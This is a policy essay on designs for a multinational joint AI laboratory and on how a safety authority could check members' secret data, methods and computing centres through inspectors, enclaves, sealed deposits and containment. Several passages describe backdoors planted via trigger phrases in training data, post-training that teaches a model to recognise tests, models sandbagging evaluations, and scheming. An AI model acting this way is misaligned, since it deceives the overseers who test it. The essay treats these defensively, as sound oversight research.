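Seven European states began setting up a joint AI laboratory in December 2026, and researchers have been publishing designs for such labs since 2023. Supporters often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Miles Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the name covers very different plans. Some would concentrate advanced development in one place, while others would add a public lab to the existing companies.

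An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers using a lot of data and thousands of specialized chips. A member state could supply data, chips, the code that runs the training, or a model it has already trained, and it might want to keep any of these secret.

### Who would join, and with what

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computing centres but could not on their own keep up with the United States and China. By their count, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Members would pool computing power, staff and data, and pay partly in kind. Most of the data developers need is already public. The valuable part is written or labelled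 by experts and is expensive and usually private, so members would share the cost of producing more and add their own proprietary datasets. Companies might also license theirs to the partnership. Public AI (2025) had proposed a similar "Airbus for AI" two months earlier.

In a 2026 Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project centred on the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the organization through which states jointly owned communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. They would contribute money, services or products, and one or more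 companies would develop the AI under contract. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and is sure that many of its details are wrong.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025, proposes a mainly European lab. It would start with the EU and its closest neighbours, plus trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and would cost €30–35 billion over three years. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) instead proposes merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into the merged lab.

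Miotti and colleagues' *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) is an older plan and the most restrictive. It proposed that one exclusive consortium develop AGI in a central facility, while a moratorium barred everyone else from developing it.

### Who would hold the secrets

Abecassis and colleagues want any agreement to protect members' existing intellectual property and to provide for sharing whatever the partnership develops, including industrial secrets. ITER's treaty makes a similar distinction between background and generated information. The distinction is harder to maintain in AI because, as Abecassis and colleagues note, leading labs rely mainly on trade secrets, not patents. A patent publishes an invention but bars others from using it for a time, so a partner can read it without gaining a right to it. Courts cannot make engineers forget a trade secret, which loses its value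 once rivals know it.

If South Korea contributed a secret method for filtering training text and a team from four countries spent a year improving it, the improvement would belong to the partnership, but nobody could use it without the Korean original. France and Germany faced the same problem with Dassault's existing methods.

Goldstein and Salib want partners in a joint lab to learn each other's secrets, and they call leaks between the two countries' researchers "a feature". They argue that because copying a model costs almost nothing, a country that is ahead could let its rival catch up at once, so that neither gains a decisive military advantage. A promise to share would not be credible, because a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. A joint lab would solve this problem if it were the best in the world, because both countries would know they had the best model.

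But the same temptation could return when the two countries decide what to contribute. Each government could send good researchers and keep its newest method at home. A full-scale rival lab would be difficult to hide because, as Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the most advanced AI relies on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. A training method would be easier to hide because it can fit in a short document.

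MacAskill worries more that a member will seize the finished product. If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. For this purpose the United States would count as one of nine founders, even though it would hold a majority of the votes. Cryptographers already know how to split a key into nine shares so that any six can rebuild it but any five reveal nothing. All the founders' leaders could also use kill switches to shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

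Splitting an encryption key protects a stored model better than a running one. To run the model, a data centre normally has to load the decrypted weights, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them.

The Centre for Future Generations suggests tiers of membership, which could let the lab admit more countries later while protecting sensitive technology. Research programs with different security requirements would run side by side, so a new member might work on medical applications, for instance, without seeing the code for training the largest models. This would protect secrets from members in the outer tiers, but core members could still want to hide things from each other.

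### What an overseer could see

The most specific right of access is in MacAskill's draft treaty. A member would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to accept oversight to verify that it was not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. This rule applies to models that members train outside the project, not to the data or chips they supply to it. For those contributions, the draft requires only that the finished models undergo extensive testing and that development follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety rules that members would approve by a two-thirds vote.

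MacAskill also lists major decisions that need a two-thirds vote, including deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the project's agreements, but not inspecting a contribution. Unless members treated an inspection as enforcement, a simple majority would decide. The United States would have that majority by itself, so it could order an inspection of a Dutch component and block one of an American component.

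Miotti and colleagues want constant oversight of models during development, with methods to abort training if dangerous capabilities appear. This resembles the French regulator's hold points at ITER, except that the overseer could stop work at any moment instead of at agreed stages. But the overseer would have to notice a danger before stopping a run, and a model can look normal while it picks up a fault from a member's data.

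The Centre for Future Generations proposes two independent expert boards, one to advise on the lab's mission and one to advise on building and releasing larger systems. Member countries would keep ultimate control, so a board would need their support to open a member's dataset.

Some plans give more attention to security than to safety. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy 2025), a design paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, takes its precedents from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. According to a summary published by PYMNTS, the paper covers how to protect proprietary research, prevent leaks and respond to global security threats. The comparison suits containment better than inspection, because staff at a virus laboratory normally know which virus they are handling, while staff at a joint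 AI lab might not know what was in a partner's data. The centre's earlier *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international lab, so a fault there would be especially serious.

Abecassis and colleagues do not discuss what an overseer could access or who could inspect a national dataset. They treat responsible development as a goal and a way to attract researchers, and they want to combine oversight by member states with freedom for the lab's managers, but they describe no safety authority. Goldstein and Salib also say almost nothing about an overseer's access. They argue that a joint lab could monitor safety more responsibly than two labs racing each other, because a race gives each side a reason to spend less on keeping AI under control. They also want each country to adapt the shared model to its own values, but do not explain who would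 check the adapted versions.

Google DeepMind (2023) warned that a joint safety research project might struggle to get adequate access to developers' most capable models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that third parties could verify how a lab secures its weights without seeing them, as in nuclear inspections. Like NATO's security inspectors, these third parties could report that the weights were well protected, but not whether the model was safe.

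### The parts a member could supply

The proposals mention data, computing power and staff more often than they separate the technical parts of a model. The parts carry different risks:

| Component | What a partner could copy | What a hidden fault could do | Can the lab remove it after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The files, and sometimes passages that the finished model repeats | Teach the model errors or a harmful response to a secret phrase | Only reliably by training again without the data |
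| Code and training methods | The whole method, which a departing engineer may remember | Reward behaviour that merely looks safe | It can replace the code, but the effect on the weights remains |
| Weights of an existing model | The complete model | Pass hidden behaviour to models built from it | Yes if the model runs separately, otherwise no |
| Test sets | The questions and answers | Let a dangerous model pass | Yes, unless the lab has also trained on them |
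| Chips and computing centres | Little of a chip's design | Leak or alter other members' work | Later work can move elsewhere, but nobody can recall a stolen copy |

A fault in training data may be accidental, such as medical records with the wrong units, or deliberate. For example, someone could add documents in which a rare phrase comes just before instructions for sabotaging a computer network. The model would learn to connect the phrase with the instructions, and would behave normally whenever the phrase was absent.

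Testing alone is unlikely to find such a phrase. If it consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years. Test flights could not replace the Euro Hawk's missing design evidence for much the same reason.

Weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief gets the whole model without paying for its training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. If a member supplies an existing model as the starting point for the joint one, its partners receive everything they need to run it. The owner could instead run the model on its own computers and use it to answer the lab's requests, much as a state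 supplies a sealed component. But if the lab trains the joint model on those answers, the joint model may pick up some of the original's hidden behaviour.

Test sets have to be secret for reasons of safety as well as ownership. If developers know the questions, they can train the model to answer them, and a good score then proves little. Some test sets also contain dangerous information. For example, a defence ministry might want to check whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, which requires a list of correct answers. The developers should not see that list, even if they are from the ministry's own country.

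A member that lends a computing centre reveals little about how its chips work, but gains physical control over the machines that process the other members' secrets. Abecassis and colleagues warn that foreign providers could insert vulnerabilities, manipulate a model's behaviour or cut off access. They would therefore use as little computing power as possible from outside the membership, though they expect that better hardware security could reduce the danger. Their warning concerns outsiders, but a member that supplied a centre would have the same technical opportunities.

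### What training does to a contribution

Engineers who distrust a valve or a radar know where it is and can replace it, but training data has no such location in the finished model.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next data point. Member A supplies the number 8, which moves the weight to 4. Member B supplies 10, which moves it to 7. The lab then discovers that A's number was wrong. Training on B's number alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 5. Subtracting the 4 that A's step added leaves 3 instead, because B's step depended on where A's step had left the weight.

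Real training follows the same pattern:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* × *g*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *w*ₜ is the weights after *t* steps, *x*ₜ is the next batch of data, *η* sets the step size, and *g* is the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest. Because *g* depends on the current weights, each batch affects every step that follows. Anyone can redo the calculation for one weight, but for hundreds of billions the only sure method is to train the model again without A's data.

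Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn about the reliability of these figures. Such costs change the authority's bargaining position once training is over. Before training, it can refuse a dataset, and the owner bears most of the loss. Afterwards, in a lab with ten members sharing costs equally, repeating a $6.6 billion run would cost the owner $660 million and the other nine almost $6 billion, so those nine would have a strong reason to overlook doubts about the data.

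A lab can reduce this problem by saving copies of the model during training and using the most doubtful data last. If it had to remove that data, it could then return to an earlier copy and repeat only part of the training. It can also run a member's model as a separate service that it can switch off, much as the space station's leaking tunnel can be isolated. These measures work only if somebody doubts the contribution early enough to plan for its removal.

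The owner may not know about the fault either. A ministry that supplies ten million documents may never have read most of them, and its experts cannot predict in detail what a model will learn from them. Reading the secret data would help a safety authority, but it would not be enough to establish whether the finished model was safe.

### Federated learning: contributing data without handing it over

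In federated learning, data stay with their owners while the participants train a shared model. Abecassis and colleagues cite a collaboration between GENCI, the French agency for scientific supercomputing, and the University of Bristol as evidence that countries can pool computing power this way without giving up control of their datasets.

A coordinator sends the current model to each member. Each member trains it for a while on its own data and returns the changed weights. The coordinator then averages them, usually giving more influence to members with more data:

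*w* = (*n*₁/*n*) × *w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × *w*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is the first member's version of the model, *n*₁ is the amount of data it used, and *n* is the total for all members. The coordinator sends out the average and the cycle repeats. Hospital authorities in Lyon and Bristol could improve the same diagnostic model without exchanging patient records.

The returned weights can still reveal something about the data. In the one-weight example, a coordinator that sent out 4 and received 7 could work out that the member's number was 10. Real updates combine many examples, so reconstructing the data is much harder but sometimes still possible.

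Members can hide their individual updates by adding random numbers that cancel out. Suppose Italy wants to report a change of 3 and Poland a change of 5, and they secretly agree on the number 40. Italy sends 43 and Poland sends −35. The coordinator adds them and gets 8, the correct total, without learning either change. A safety authority that receives only these numbers cannot see the individual changes, so it cannot use them to tell which country's update was responsible if the joint model later misbehaves.

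Averaging does not prevent sabotage. A member that supplies 10% of the data can move the joint model by 1 if it reports a change of 10. The coordinator could limit the size of each change, but it would need a way to enforce the limit on numbers it could not read.

Ordinary federated learning also gives each member a complete copy of the shared model in every round, because members need the model in order to train it. That conflicts with MacAskill's plan to divide the weights among the founders. A lab might combine the two by using hardware that processes the model without showing it to the operator, but the lab would then depend on the hardware's supplier.

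### What governments have started

In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for stronger oversight of the most advanced AI. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The appeal is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

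Washington and Beijing have chosen a much narrower form of cooperation than Goldstein and Salib's proposed merger, and it doesn't require them to show each other their models. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

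On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint AI lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its initial resources at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the American chip company AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits. Participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips most used in AI. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than half the 24,000 in the German supercomputer Jupiter.

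Much of the contribution is in kind. Eska's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the companies' contribution also includes computing time and engineering help. The states would pool their computing capacity in a public consortium, which would own a non-profit company that hires the researchers and chooses the projects. The lab is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

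EFAI's founders have promised open science, which could make oversight easier than in the other plans because anyone can examine published data and code. But they also hope the lab will produce new companies, and anyone planning a start-up has a reason to keep a method private. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the launch document does not set licences for results, models or weights. The article describes an advisory committee that will help choose the lab's leaders and first research topics, but mentions no separate safety authority.

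The founders have not said which sites will provide the computing hours or how many hours each state will supply. Those choices will determine whose technicians have physical access to the machines that the other members' researchers use.

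## Ways for an AI safety authority to check a component its owner will not share

Suppose ten states run a joint laboratory and three of them supply parts of its next model. Norway lends a computing centre. Japan contributes ten million unpublished scientific texts, many of them from its companies. France provides a post-training method, which adjusts a model after its main training on text, for example by rewarding answers that experts prefer. Japan will not show its texts to the other members, and France will not explain its method.

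The laboratory's safety authority could send cleared inspectors to the owner, ask another member's institute for a verdict, run tests inside protected hardware, hold a sealed copy for emergencies, or refuse or contain the component. Several of these methods come from cipher approval, centrifuge inspection and the space station. AI makes each of them harder, partly because there can be millions of documents to check and training mixes the contributions together.

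### Inspectors at the owner's site

Japan and the authority first agree on a question, such as whether the texts contain weapons instructions or planted phrases. Japan vets the inspectors and may reject individuals, but not everyone the authority proposes. Before the visit, it gives the authority a hash of every document, which is a short number calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors pick documents at random from the list of hashes, so Japan cannot prepare a clean selection for them.

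The authority's inspectors read the documents on Japanese computers with no outside connection. Japan checks their notes for secrets before they leave, but it cannot change their verdict. The authority learns what is in the documents its inspectors read. The other members learn only the result, for example that the collection is acceptable once Japan removes 40 documents.

Outside access to AI systems already works partly like this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions secure physical facilities and tight limits on the questions outsiders may ask, and argues that routine scrutiny will need methods that work on a larger scale.

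A calculation shows why. If a fraction *p* of the documents is faulty and inspectors read *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one faulty document is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Faulty documents among ten million | *p* | Chance of finding one in 3,000 | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 250 | 0.000025 | 7% | About 120,000 |
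| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.3% | About 3 million |

At five minutes a document, one inspector could read 3,000 documents in about six weeks, but three million would take about 140 working years. (The formula assumes an endless supply of documents. If there are exactly ten million and the inspector reads none of them twice, the three million falls to about 2.6 million, which would still take about 120 working years.) Reading a sample is therefore a practical way to find common faults, such as a badly scanned journal, but not a few documents that a saboteur has planted.

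The authority can instead take a scanning program to Japan and run it over the whole collection. If the program wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, that leaves 10,000 to read, which four inspectors could do in about five weeks. Even a mediocre scanner can be useful, because finding one planted document shows the inspectors what to look for. If the scanner has a 20% chance of recognizing each of ten planted documents, the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

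That calculation assumes the scanner might miss one planted document and catch the next. If the saboteur has used a trick the scanner's developers never thought of, the scanner will probably miss all ten. The authority can measure the scanner's weaknesses by hiding faulty documents of its own in a copy of the collection and counting how many the scanner finds, but this tests only for faults the authority can imagine.

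Inspectors are also a poor choice for checking short secrets. Nobody can memorize ten million documents, but France's method might fit on ten pages, and an inspector who understands it well enough to judge it will remember it after the inspection.

### A verdict from another member's institute

France might prefer to reveal its method to one institute instead of an authority staffed by ten states. In a second-party evaluation, the members agree in advance on a list of qualified national institutes. The authority writes the questions and picks an institute that France accepts, such as Canada's. France and Canada sign a secrecy agreement, and Canadian engineers read the code, apply the method to a small model and try to make it fail. They report whether the method is safe to use, and under what conditions. The authority receives the verdict and the tests behind it, and the other members receive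 only the verdict.

National institutes already test foreign models. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, says that in December 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly evaluated o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, before deployment.

The institutes have good reasons to keep such work among a few states. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by whether the British and American institutes should give it to an international network of institutes by default, decide case by case, or normally withhold it. Evaluation standards belong in the first group. Model weights, proprietary datasets, secret algorithms and pre-release test results belong in the last, although the institutes might still share these with individual trusted allies. The proposal predates any joint laboratory and covers only two institutes, but it fits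 an arrangement in which one foreign agency examines the secret and everyone else receives only its verdict.

The authority has to trust an institute that may have its own interests. If a Canadian institute evaluates a French component, its engineers might use what they learn in a Canadian model. They might also go easy on France because a French institute will evaluate a Canadian component next year. The authority can reduce the risk of leniency by never letting two states evaluate each other's components, and by occasionally asking another institute to repeat the work, though each repetition reveals the secret to one more state. A small laboratory may also have only two or three members whose institutes can find a subtle fault.

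### Tests inside protected hardware

Sometimes both the owner and the authority have secrets to protect. If Japan saw the authority's scanner, it would know what the authority looks for, and a dishonest official could remove those signs from the next collection. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of AI needs to protect the evaluators' secrets as well as the owners'.

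An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents the chip encrypts, so that even the people who run the computer cannot read them. Remote attestation lets somebody far away check which software the enclave is running before sending it anything secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain both in detail. In outline, a test of a secret model would proceed as follows:

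1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognize the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, from the basic firmware up to the test program, the computer records its hash.
4. The authority and the owner each send the enclave a random number. The chip replies with a signed report containing that number, the hashes and a new public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only this enclave can read. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
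5. Both sides compare the hashes with those of software they have read and rebuilt from its source code. If any hash differs, they send nothing.
6. The owner encrypts the model with the enclave's key and sends it. The authority does the same with its test questions.
7. The enclave runs the tests, sends the agreed results to the agreed people and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The operator of the computers could read the data only with help from the chip's manufacturer or by finding a flaw in the chip or the software. According to *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), researchers have found such flaws in earlier enclaves, including ways to infer secrets from a chip's side effects.

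The fifth step is difficult if the test program or the model's own code is also secret, because nobody can approve code they are not allowed to read. Trask and colleagues propose that the owner black out the secret passages while the enclave checks that they call only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code cannot either.

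The authority learns the agreed results and, if the contract allows, the model's answers. The partners can receive less. *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a pilot that added random noise to every count before release and hid any result below five. If one record can change a count by at most one, noise at the pilot's level shifts the result by more than three only about 5% of the time. These protections work well for health statistics, but they would hide three planted documents from a safety authority. The authority should receive exact counts of dangerous findings, and the partners can receive the protected counts.

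### What the trials have shown

The non-profit OpenMined ran an early trial in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and UK AISI, using a small public model, GPT-2, and five rows from a set of biology questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. The data transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people used the rest of the time to review and approve the code. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not protect anyone's real secrets.

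In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge tested a public Llama model with eight billion parameters in an enclave. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and had little memory, so they had to compress the model. The compressed model answered 51% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens, or fragments of text, cost $0.12 on the graphics chip, $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave and $5.80 in the enclave. Using ordinary processors raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave more than doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on graphics chips to be much cheaper.

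In this design, the enclave publishes the hash of the model it tested along with the score, so people who use the model later can check that it is the same one. A joint laboratory would need this feature to prevent a member from submitting a well-behaved model for inspection and then running a different one.

In the plan for a joint project that he published after his Berkeley lecture, Brundage wrote that a full-size model would not fit in the protected parts of the chips then available. In June 2026, however, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran a test on GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight graphics chips. It used a tool that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that encryption made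 this about a third slower, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use, because the tool makes the main processor send instructions to the graphics chips one at a time and the computer has to encrypt each exchange. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves and has a commercial interest in the result. GLM-5.1 was also already public, so the trial did not put a secret at risk.

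*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that, in a Google pilot in August 2026, outsiders had tested a version of Gemini without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The non-profit AVERI used questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own set on harmful content in the local context. The pilot is the closest any trial has come to what a joint laboratory would need, because a government institute examined a secret foreign model with secret questions.

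The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was one of Google's smaller ones and ran on a single graphics chip. In their technical report, Trask and colleagues describe the procedure but publish no scores. They list several weaknesses. Some of Google's code used proprietary methods that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly. Google's services signed and checked the attestation report, although Google owned both the model and the computers. A joint laboratory would need someone other than the owner to sign and check the report, preferably several members together.

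Several parts of this have worked separately. Testers have kept both the weights and the questions secret with a small commercial model, and they have run a very large model in enclaves, but that model's weights were public. None of these trials involved training a model inside an enclave, and nobody has shown that members could protect their data during a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. Trask and colleagues describe tests across many machines as their next step, and the 2024 trial's report warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster might reveal secrets.

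Japan's collection would be easier in some respects, because scanning can be split cleanly among separate machines. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a platform on which hospitals can test medical AI on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), language models processed private text inside protected hardware while a separate model with eight billion parameters monitored them. One of these experiments used 250 documents, far fewer than ten million.

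Members would also have to trust the company that makes the chips, which is probably American, and whoever operates them. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the same test on several manufacturers' hardware. They would then need to trust only one of the manufacturers, but every additional machine would hold a copy of the secret, and a flaw in any of them could leak it. Bogdanov (2023), in *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies*, argued that each ally should control some of the infrastructure, and noted that no cloud company then offered a suitable system that worked across providers. Bogdanov's employer, the Estonian firm Cybernetica, develops such technology.

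### A sealed deposit

Companies that buy important software sometimes ask a third party to keep a copy of the source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. France could make a similar deposit. It would encrypt a complete description of its method, with the code and settings, and give the authority the hash so that nobody could replace the contents unnoticed. It would also divide the key among itself, the authority and a neutral custodian, so that any two of them could open the deposit. The authority could then open it without France's agreement, but only if the custodian agreed.

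The contract would list the events that allow the deposit to be opened. These might include a serious accident, a failed safety test that France has not explained within 30 days, or France's departure from the laboratory. If one of them occurred, a few named inspectors would read the relevant part and tell the other members the cause of the fault but not the method. Until then, the authority would know only that the deposit existed.

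The owner's expected loss from the deposit is small. With the earlier illustrative figures, France's expected loss from showing the method to the authority is 5 units. If there is a one in ten chance that a trigger ever occurs, its expected loss from the deposit is only 0.5 units.

However, the deposited files could be incomplete or out of date, and nobody would notice until an emergency. To prevent this, an enclave could test the method when France submits it, by applying it to a small model and comparing the result with one that France has already supplied. Members might also disagree about whether a trigger has occurred while the faulty model is still running, so the contract should set a deadline and name the person who decides. Even if everything works, the authority reads the method only after the harm has begun. A deposit is therefore better for finding the cause of a failure than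 for preventing one, and it should supplement another check.

### Refusal or containment

If the owner accepts none of these checks, the authority can keep the part out of the model or admit it in a form that the laboratory can switch off. For example, Japan's texts could go into a separate search service, and the model would search them there instead of training on them. If the texts later proved faulty, the laboratory could disconnect the service, and none of their content would remain in the weights. The authority would learn about the collection only from the answers, which it could log and examine. The partners would learn whatever their own searches showed them.

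Containment has drawbacks. A model usually makes better use of material it has trained on than of material it looks up. If Japan ran the service on its own computers, it could see what the other nine members were looking up. The laboratory would also need to keep the service's answers out of later training data, because training on them would bring the unchecked texts into the model.

The laboratory also has to be able to keep working without the contained part, as the space station could without its leaking tunnel but not without the whole Russian module. Engineers could switch that part off for a day every month to check that nothing important has come to depend on it.

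France's method cannot be contained in this way because its purpose is to change the weights, so the authority has to check it or refuse it. The authority can save a copy of the model from before post-training and return to it if the method later looks suspicious, but this would not undo any use of the finished model in the meantime.

### Checking the three contributions

For each part, the authority should start with the safety question and ask for the least information that answers it:

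| Contribution | Safety question | Least disclosure that answers it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's computing centre | Can anyone there read or alter other members' work? | Signed reports of the software on every chip, access logs and visits to the machine halls | Use the centre only for public data, and repeat a sample of its work elsewhere |
| Japan's scientific texts | Do they contain planted phrases, weapons instructions or serious errors? | Hashes of all the documents, exact counts of what a scanner flags, and on-site reading of flagged documents | A separate search service, or training on the texts last |
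| France's post-training method | Does it produce safe behaviour, or only behaviour that passes tests? | A verdict from another member's institute, the model before and after the method, and a list of the data and tests that France used | A published method instead |

Norway does not need to explain how it cools its machines or who its other customers are. The authority mainly needs to know that the chips are running the software the members approved, which remote attestation can establish. Visits are still necessary, because a technician could tamper with the machines in ways the signed attestation reports do not cover. Researchers have also proposed chips that enforce rules that several states set and update together. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes one such design as a research concept, so Norway could not install it yet.

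If Norway refuses attestation, the laboratory can repeat some of the centre's calculations elsewhere. If the centre has altered one training step in 1,000, repeating 3,000 random steps gives a 95% chance of catching it, but the same check would almost certainly miss a single altered step among a million. Large groups of chips often produce slightly different results from identical instructions, so a small alteration could also pass for normal variation.

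The hashes stop Japan from preparing a special sample for the inspectors. They also let the training program reject any file that was not in the collection the authority scanned. Without this second check, even a perfect inspection of ten million documents would prove little about the documents the laboratory used. Japan could still hand over fewer texts than it promised, but that would be a dispute about its contribution rather than a safety problem.

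The French method is the hardest of the three to judge. The Canadian institute can see whether the method rewards the right behaviour, and the authority can put the same questions to the model before and after France adjusts it. Suppose the original model explains how to make a poison in 30 of 100 attempts, and the adjusted model does so in 2. The method may have made the model safer, or it may only have taught it to recognize questions that look like tests. The list of data and tests helps show which happened, because an improvement that appears only on tests France had already used is suspicious. The authority should therefore keep some questions that France has never seen.

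### Testing the trained model as a whole

The authority might accept all three contributions and still end up with an unsafe model. Suppose the Japanese collection includes old toxicology papers whose final paragraphs correct a mistaken dose given earlier. An inspector would reasonably pass them because they include the correction. The French method rewards short answers, and the Canadian institute finds nothing wrong with that. But the finished model might give a doctor the mistaken dose without the correction. Neither contribution is faulty by itself, so examining them separately would not reveal the problem.

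Testing every combination of contributions in advance is impractical, because each added contribution doubles the number of combinations, from 8 with three contributions to 1,024 with ten. The laboratory can train a few small models, for instance with and without the Japanese texts, for early warning of trouble, but larger models sometimes behave differently. The authority therefore has to test the actual model on saved copies during training, after post-training, and again before anyone uses it.

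Whole-model tests cannot replace the checks on the parts. Testing is unlikely to reveal a planted phrase, so the authority has a better chance of finding it in the data. A model might also behave well because it can tell when it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues list models that deliberately perform badly in evaluations among the problems auditors face. Tools that read a model's internal activations may help, since they don't rely only on its answers, but the techniques are young. The Pour Demain trial showed that such tools can run inside an enclave on a very large model, but it did not show that they can find a hidden fault.

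The testers will probably need access to the complete model. If the members have divided its weights among themselves, an enclave would let the authority test the model without giving any member a full copy. Before training begins, members should agree on how testers will get access, because once training ends there will be pressure to use the model quickly.

### Contract terms that put the cost of refusal on the owner

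In the model of the owner's choice, the methods above mostly reduce *q* × *L*, the expected loss from a leak. The agreement that sets up the laboratory can raise *R*, the owner's loss from refusing, mainly through an evidence-before-use clause. Under this clause, no contribution enters training or operation until the authority has recorded that it has enough evidence, so the authority does not have to prove that the part is dangerous. This settles the burden of proof in advance, which NASA and Roscosmos had not done for the Russian tunnel.

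A few additional terms would make the clause work:

- The contract lists the evidence for each contribution, and the owner confirms before signing that the evidence exists and that it may release it. Germany discovered too late that its drone contract had not secured this.
- The owner obtains any export licence or third-party consent at the same stage, and the licence names the authority's staff.
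- A contribution counts toward the owner's share of votes, computing time or commercial rights only after the authority accepts it.
- If the owner has not supplied the evidence by a set date, the laboratory starts using the fallback, and the owner pays the difference in cost.
- An owner that has concealed or falsified evidence pays a large part of any retraining. An owner that honestly did not know about a fault pays only its normal share.
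- The authority compensates the owner if its staff leak a secret.

In the earlier example, ten members split the $6.6 billion cost of repeating a training run equally, so each owes $660 million. If the contract penalizes concealment by making a dishonest owner pay half, that owner owes $3.3 billion and the other nine owe about $370 million each. A limit on the owner's liability may be necessary, since few parliaments would approve an unlimited amount.

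The authority should also decide how much weight to give evidence that the owner wrote itself. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that one of its systems was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers do not want. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed it externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and raised new concerns that affected its scope. They warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. A member state defending its own contribution would be under similar pressure, so the clause should require material that a reviewer can test, not just a signed assurance.

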